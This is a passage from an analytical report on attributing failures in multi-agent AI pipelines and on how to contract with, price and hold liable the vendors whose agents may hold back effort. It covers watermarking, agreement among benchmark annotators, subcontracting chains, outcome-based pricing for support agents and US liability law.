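In tests on conversations among four to six agents, this method assigned 82–87% of tokens to the right agent. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, which had to guess from the text alone, got 19–32% right, little better than chance. The marks did not significantly change the agents' accuracy on 100 arithmetic and 100 school mathematics problems. With four real authors, expanding the list of candidates from four to twelve by adding the keys of agents that had taken no part lowered token accuracy only from 86.3% to 86.0%.

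Failure attribution requires more than knowing who wrote each passage. When Nian and colleagues used the marks to restore names to the anonymous records and then asked the judge who was to blame, component accuracy rose from 0–4% to 21–24%. They call this usable attribution, but it is lower than the 29% that Zhang and colleagues give for guessing at random among the agents that took part, on the same set of records.

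The marks would help even less in the research pipeline. All the tests used transcripts that preserve each agent's words, but the client's report contains only the writing agent's words, because that agent rewrote everything it received. Even a perfect reading of the marks would attribute the whole report to the writing agent. If the search agent missed the decisive paper, nothing in the report would carry the search agent's key. The marks suit a document to which several agents contribute finished passages. Even there, a single wrong figure is too short to carry a readable signature, so the auditor would have to rely on the text around it.

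The scheme also depends on every vendor applying its key as its model writes, and a vendor that rents a model through an API usually can't alter how the provider picks tokens. Later editing weakens the marks. In tests where the auditor already knew the boundaries between passages, translating the text into French and back lowered token accuracy by about 2 points, and going through Chinese lowered it by about 5. Nian and colleagues say that heavier rewriting weakens the marks further, and they did not test deliberate removal or forgery. A vendor that held back effort could mark the output of a cheap model just as easily as that of a strong one.

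### How far the experts agree

All these accuracy figures measure agreement with human labels, and the people who label the records often disagree. In TraceElephant, three annotators with experience debugging such systems first worked independently. Chen and colleagues measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and found 0.72 for components and 0.64 for steps. The annotators then discussed the doubtful cases until they all agreed. In Who&When, each expert marked 15% to 30% of their own first-round labels as uncertain.

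*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of these disagreements have no correct resolution, because two experts can reasonably disagree about how the agents should have approached the task. If one expert thinks the agents should have searched the web first and the other would accept writing code straight away, they will identify different steps as the first mistake.

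The MP-Bench benchmark keeps the disagreements among its annotators. Three experts independently reviewed 289 runs and flagged every step they thought contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert flagged, all three flagged 16%, two flagged 28%, and only one flagged 56%. Disagreement looks larger here than it would in TraceElephant, because experts who may flag any number of steps can differ over minor mistakes while agreeing on the main one. The results still suggest that a single reader's verdict, whether human or machine, is weak evidence against a vendor.

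In and colleagues score a judge by how well it ranks the steps, giving the most credit for placing at the top the steps that all three experts flagged. A perfect ranking scores 1. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.79 on short runs and 0.44 on long ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. They conclude that earlier benchmarks underrated models by accepting only one answer. That is partly right, but a score of 0.44 still leaves a lot of room for error on long runs. Combining the verdicts of three different models raised the score on long runs to as much as 0.50. A payer could also combine verdicts from several models, and act only when they agree.

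Whether a diagnosis should name one error or several depends on what the payer wants it for. *DCFA* (2026) defends searching for one decisive error because that is the most useful place to make a repair. *ASCon* (2026) allows a diagnosis to name several faulty agents, each with its own faulty steps and types of failure. The longer list is fairer for deciding who did poor work because it includes the analysis agent that misread a table in an already outdated paper.

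*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that agreement between readers would show only that their labels are reproducible, not that they identify the true cause. An agent may also be the wrong thing to blame. The client's instructions may have been ambiguous, or nobody may have been assigned to compare the finished text with the source, but a benchmark that requires a responsible component will still record one.

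### Why a decisive error does not prove low effort

In the earlier example, the client's suspicion that the search agent had held back rose from 10% to 16.5% after one wrong report. Suppose a judge then reads the record of that report and blames the search agent. If the judge is right 66% of the time, as in TraceElephant, and its mistakes are split equally between the other two agents, its verdict raises the suspicion to 24%. A judge that was never wrong would raise it only to 31%, the figure for a client who knows that the search step failed.

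Agents in some roles also get blamed more often than others. In all three TraceElephant systems, the components that browse the web or edit code account for roughly half of the failures, probably because websites and software behave unpredictably. A client who counted verdicts would repeatedly find the search agent at fault, even if it worked hard. To infer low effort from the count, the client would need to know how often a diligent agent in the same role gets blamed.

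The annotators of Who&When ran into the same difficulty. When a browsing agent came back without the information, they had to visit the websites themselves to find out whether it was there. This check distinguishes a failure of the agent from bad luck, but it doesn't show whether the agent used a cheap model or a good one that happened to perform badly.

Ordinary run records aren't designed to show how much effort each agent made. The fields that Chen and colleagues list for each step include the agent's name, full input, output and exchanges with tools, but not the model that ran or the number of tokens it used. Showing effort would require further entries, each of which has weaknesses.

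| Entry in the record | What it could show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Model used for each request | Whether the component used the strong model or the cheap one | The log may give the model that the vendor ordered, while a reseller served another |
| Tokens used, by model | How large a budget the component spent | A component can pad its output, and a better model may need fewer tokens |
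| Checks run, with the tool logs | Whether the component opened the cited paper or recomputed the figure | Opening a paper does not mean using it properly |
| Instructions received | Whether the check was this component's job | The vendor may add instructions that the record leaves out |

Tool logs are the most useful evidence that existing run records already contain. If the search agent cites a paper it never opened, the log shows this even if the citation is correct. The payer would still need a baseline, such as the number of sources the same agent opened in test runs at full effort.

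A vendor that keeps its own run records can falsify them. Chen and colleagues collected theirs with a program that sits between the agents and the language model and copies every request and response, without changing the agents. A payer who ran such a program could see which model each component requested and count the visible tokens, but could not see what happened on the provider's side. Vendors that guard their prompts as trade secrets might also refuse to connect to it.

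The payer should also keep records of successful runs. In the running example, a component that holds back effort still completes its task 80% of the time, so records of failures alone would miss most of its careless work. Who&When, TraceElephant and MP-Bench contain only failures, which are what a developer looking for bugs needs.

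## One contract with a lead vendor or one with each component

Most payers sign only one contract. The client in the running example would probably order the research report from a *lead vendor*, the firm that takes the order and is responsible for the result, and might never learn that three agents worked on it. How much the client has to pay for effort depends on who owns the agents and, if the lead vendor buys some of them from other firms, on whether the client can see the terms of those purchases.

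### When one firm owns every component

A firm that owns all three agents chooses effort for all of them at once. If they all work, the firm spends 3 on effort and the report is good 85.7% of the time, compared with 51.2% if none of them works. The client therefore has to promise 3/(0.857 − 0.512) = 8.69 for a good report, which comes to 7.45 on average. Three separate firms would cost the client 19.0.

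The single owner is cheaper because one promised payment motivates effort from all three agents. Separate firms each need a promise of 7.39 to make their own contribution worthwhile, and the client owes all three sums for a good report. An owner of all three agents loses its whole payment if any one of them fails. A single owner is also cheaper with backups, where the client promises 2,666 once for effort from all three agents instead of once for each agent. As long as effort never lowers the chance of success, a single owner never needs a larger promise than separate owners need in total.

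A single contract also lowers how much a good report must be worth before effort from all three research agents is worth paying for, from 55 to 21.6. Nobody holds back because they expect the others to hold back. The vendor takes over finding the agent that failed, and it can read its own logs and swap its own components. The client needs to know only whether the report was good, but still faces one hidden-effort problem, because the vendor can run cheap models everywhere without the client seeing it.

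Few vendors own every component they sell. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, observe that sellers of agents largely get their models from outside providers or adapt open ones. By contrast, Salesforce (2026), which agreed in June to buy the customer-service company Fin, describes Fin's agent as running on Fin's own model, Apex. A lead vendor that does buy components has the same problem with its suppliers that the client originally had.

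### Passing the contract down the chain

Feldman and colleagues compared two arrangements in their packet network. The sender can contract with every node, or only with the first, which then contracts with the second, and so on. In the earlier example, the sender promised its three nodes 1.17, 1.11 and 1.05 for a delivered packet. If it contracts only with the first node, it promises that node the sum, 3.33. The first node keeps 1.17 and promises 2.16 to the second, which keeps 1.11 and promises the remaining 1.05 to the third. The sender pays an average of 2.71 per packet either way, so its profit is the same.

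No node gains by offering the next one less. Each promised payment just covers the next node's expected cost, so a node that was offered less would drop the packet and nobody would earn anything.

The sender deals only with the first node, but it must still know how many nodes the path has and what forwarding costs each one. If it doesn't know the costs, it has to pay nodes more than their costs to get them to report honestly. A node can then offer the next one less than the sender intended and keep the difference, and nodes that expect this may stop reporting honestly. Feldman and colleagues leave open whether passed-down contracts can work when the sender doesn't know the costs.

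Both kinds of knowledge are scarce in AI services. A vendor's costs are usually private and change whenever it changes models. The path may not exist when the client signs, because an AI agent can choose its helpers during the job. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists the options an agent might have: do the task itself, use a sub-agent whose abilities it knows, hire an outside agent it already trusts, or try one it has never worked with.

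The most important condition for cost is that a node that drops a packet never succeeds by luck. The research pipeline doesn't meet this condition, because components that hold back still succeed 80% of the time, which makes passed-down contracts very expensive. Suppose the writing vendor leads and buys search and analysis from two other firms, on terms the client can't see. The lead vendor sees only the final result, so it has to pay those firms an expected 12.67 for their effort. If it paid nothing extra and let them run cheap models, the chance of a good report would fall only from 85.7% to 60.8%, a drop of 0.249. To make the lead vendor buy the effort, the client has to promise it 12.67/0.249 = 50.8 for a good report.

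| Arrangement for the three research agents | Promise for a good report | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|
| One firm owns all three | 8.69 | 7.45 |
| The client contracts with three firms | 22.2 in total | 19.0 |
| A lead vendor buys two agents on terms that the client sets and checks | 22.2 | 19.0 |
| A lead vendor buys two agents on terms that the client can't see | 50.8 | 43.5 |
| Each firm hires the next, on terms that the client can't see | 250 | 214 |

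In the last two rows, the client pays the lead vendor rent on top of the subcontractors' rent. The lead vendor's cost of getting a good report includes its subcontractors' rent, so it needs a larger reward before it will bear that cost, and each further layer of subcontracting multiplies the problem. This does not happen in the packet network because there is no rent there.

Judging by the table, a client can keep the price down in two ways. It can write the subcontractors' rewards into the main contract and check that the lead vendor pays them, which costs no more than contracting with everyone directly. Or it can choose a lead vendor that sees its subcontractors' effort. Such a vendor has to pay them only their costs, so the client needs to promise the vendor no more than it would promise an owner. But a lead vendor that rents its model from a dishonest reseller may wrongly believe that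 it sees their effort.

### Why more handoffs cost more

Feldman and colleagues also prove that the sender should prefer a shorter path when two paths have the same total forwarding cost and the same chance of delivery. In their example, one path has two nodes with a cost of 1.5 each and loses half of the packets on every link. The other has three nodes with a cost of 1 each and loses 40.5% on every link. Both deliver about one packet in eight. With *n* nodes, a forwarding cost of *c* and a loss rate of *k*, the expected payment is

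c[(1 − k) + (1 − k)² + … + (1 − k)ⁿ]

This gives 1.5 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 1.125 for the short path and 0.595 + 0.354 + 0.211 = 1.160 for the long one. The paper prints 0.948 and 1.313, which do not follow from its formula. The short path is still lower, but it saves about 3%, not the 28% implied by the printed figures.

The saving is small because these nodes earn no rent, so a longer path only adds slightly to spending on packets that later get lost. Length matters far more when components can succeed without effort. Suppose the client can divide the research job equally among any number of separate firms, and that however many it uses, total effort costs 3 and the job succeeds 85.7% of the time with effort and 51.2% without. Expected pay is then 7.45 with one firm, 13.2 with two, 19.0 with three and 36.4 with six.

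A client would therefore want few handoffs between firms, but developers choose how finely to divide the work. *The Price of Over-Delegation* (Hoshino, 2026) models this choice as a game. Each handoff loses context, adds auditing work and dilutes responsibility. A regulator first sets a liability share, the fraction of each handoff's cost that developers bear (written here as λ because γ already has another meaning). The developers then decide where to place boundaries in a sequential workflow.

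Hoshino proves that when λ is below 1, developers split the workflow more finely than is best for society. For example, suppose successive splits are worth 10, 6, 3 and 1 to a developer, and each handoff costs everyone involved a total of 4. Two splits are best for society, but a developer that bears half of the cost makes three, because the third split is worth 3 to it and costs it only 2.

In Hoshino's model, the size of the loss does not depend on the length of the workflow, the productivity of the agents or the scale of handoff costs. Full liability would remove the loss, but enforcing liability is costly, so the best λ balances the gain from better-divided work against the cost of enforcement. The loss that remains at the best λ grows with the square of the enforcement cost, so halving that cost removes about three-quarters of the loss. Cheaper records of who did what could therefore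 be worth more than they first appear. Hoshino's optimum is for society as a whole and does not count rent as a loss, because rent only moves money from the client to the vendors. The client bears that rent, so it may want fewer handoffs than a regulator would.

### AI agents sold by the outcome

Some vendors already sell agents under a contract like the one the theory recommends, which pays a fixed sum for success and nothing for failure. *Outcome Unit Gross Margin Is the Test of Outcome-Based AI Pricing* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a survey in which 23% of companies building AI products used outcome-based pricing, up from 18% six months earlier. The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works* reports that OpenAI now offers some large customers outcome-based pricing for tasks such as handling support requests.

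Customer support is the most developed market. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* gives Fin's terms, and Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options* includes a Salesforce executive's explanation of the rules for its Help Agent. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) defines the resolutions that Zendesk bills for, and Zendesk (2026) describes the records that buyers receive.

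| Seller | What counts as success | Who decides | What the buyer can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fin, $0.99 for most outcomes | The customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves without asking for more help | Fin, from the customer's replies or silence | Each billed conversation |
| Salesforce, $2 | At least two turns of messages, no explicitly negative final feedback, and either no request for a human or explicitly positive feedback | Salesforce, by fixed rules | Session counts and full transcripts if there is a dispute |
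| Zendesk | The agent handles the request, and further signals confirm that the result was complete and satisfactory | A language model that Zendesk runs | A list of billed tickets, with the type of automation and the time |

Charging by result is difficult when a customer leaves without saying whether the problem was solved. Sher confirms that Fin charges for a frustrated customer who leaves after an answer, but not if it detects the frustration and passes the customer to a person. It also cancels the charge if the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help. Salesforce advertises that buyers pay nothing for a customer who "walks away unhappy". But under the rules Martin reports, a conversation in which the customer goes quiet counts as resolved after two hours in messaging or ten minutes on a call. The executive acknowledged that Salesforce can't see why somebody closes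 the tab.

Counting silence as success weakens the incentive to work. Suppose a careful agent solves 70% of customers' problems and a careless one solves 50%, and half of the customers with unsolved problems leave quietly. The seller bills 85% of conversations if its agent is careful and 75% if it isn't. At $0.99 per billed conversation, careful work earns the seller about 10 cents more per conversation, instead of the 20 cents more it would earn if it billed only for solved problems. The seller would lose money on any check that costs more than 10 cents per conversation.

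Sellers face this pressure on costs. According to Rike and Buchanan, Fin's maker first charged $0.99 for a resolution that it expected to cost $1.21, and only later earned a healthy margin. A cheaper component isn't necessarily worse, and Salesforce says that Apex resolves more queries than the best commercially available models. A buyer can't tell from the bill whether the seller saved money by using a worse component.

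Zendesk handles silence by having a model read the conversation. Zendesk (2026) describes this confirmation as independent, but one of its help pages calls the judge "our LLM", so the seller's own model decides whether the seller gets paid. Atlassian also uses its own model to decide what counts as resolved, in preparation for possible billing changes (*About customer service agent resolutions*). A model that reads only the text can't verify that a promised refund arrived.

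Sellers can also change what counts as success. Intercom's *Understanding Fin outcomes* explains that in March 2026 the company began to charge when Fin hands a customer over to a person, if the buyer designed the procedure to end that way. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* says that the company agrees on criteria with each client beforehand and may charge by the conversation for simple routing, where outcomes are a poor measure. Adam Mansfield, who advises software buyers at the consultancy UpperEdge, recommends that the order itself include definitions, examples, a dispute procedure and a way to verify bills.

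No definition can cover everything. In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) study contracts that treat situations the same even when they call for different actions. For example, a contract may treat all conversations that end in silence alike, although the agent should stop if the customer is satisfied and keep trying if the customer has given up. They prove that some loss then remains under any contract, but much of the result comes from assuming that no available contract makes the best actions an equilibrium in all such situations. They propose building agents that care about the other party's welfare, which a buyer would need some way to verify.

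The records in the table let a buyer contest a charge, but they don't show which model answered or what it checked. A buyer who doubts the count could sample the silent conversations and ask those customers whether their problem was solved.

### Who is liable when a chain of agents causes harm

A client can refuse to pay for a bad report, but a bad result may also harm someone who signed no contract. Gabison and Xian explain how US law might treat such harm. If a court regards the agent as a product, the injured person can sue any firm in the supply chain, usually without having to show carelessness. If the court regards it as a service, liability depends on whether the provider took reasonable care. The firm that hired the provider may also be liable if it chose the provider carelessly, supervised it badly, or simply controlled its work, though control generally doesn't make the firm liable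 if the provider was an independent contractor. When an AI agent picks other agents for parts of a task, Gabison and Xian expect the claim to be about bad supervision more than bad selection.

Anita Srinivasan (2026), in a post for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, argues that these rules fit poorly when one company's agent calls another's during a job. The law on component parts assumes that somebody chose the parts in advance, and an employer's liability for its agents assumes that somebody authorized what they did. Dividing damages among several wrongdoers requires evidence of what each contributed, and most multi-agent systems don't keep adequate records. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, stops companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously, but it doesn't specify how three companies should share the blame.

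She proposes that regulators require a log of every handoff, showing which agent acted, who built it, what instructions it received and what it produced. She also suggests that the law could presume the coordinating agent's developer is mainly responsible unless the developer proves otherwise. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) goes further and would make a delegating agent liable for any violation its sub-agent commits on the task. It would also require the sub-agent to hold its own certification, so that an agent couldn't lend its permissions to an unqualified sub-agent.

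Handoff logs would help courts, but the best automated methods for reading run records still identify the wrong component about a third of the time. Under a rule that holds the lead vendor responsible, the injured party has to identify only that firm. The lead vendor then has to work out which supplier to pursue, which it is better placed to do than anyone outside the pipeline.

Damages owed to the client would remove rent, as fines do. If a firm that owned all three research agents owed the client 4.45 for each bad report, the client could cut the payment for a good report from 8.69 to 4.24.
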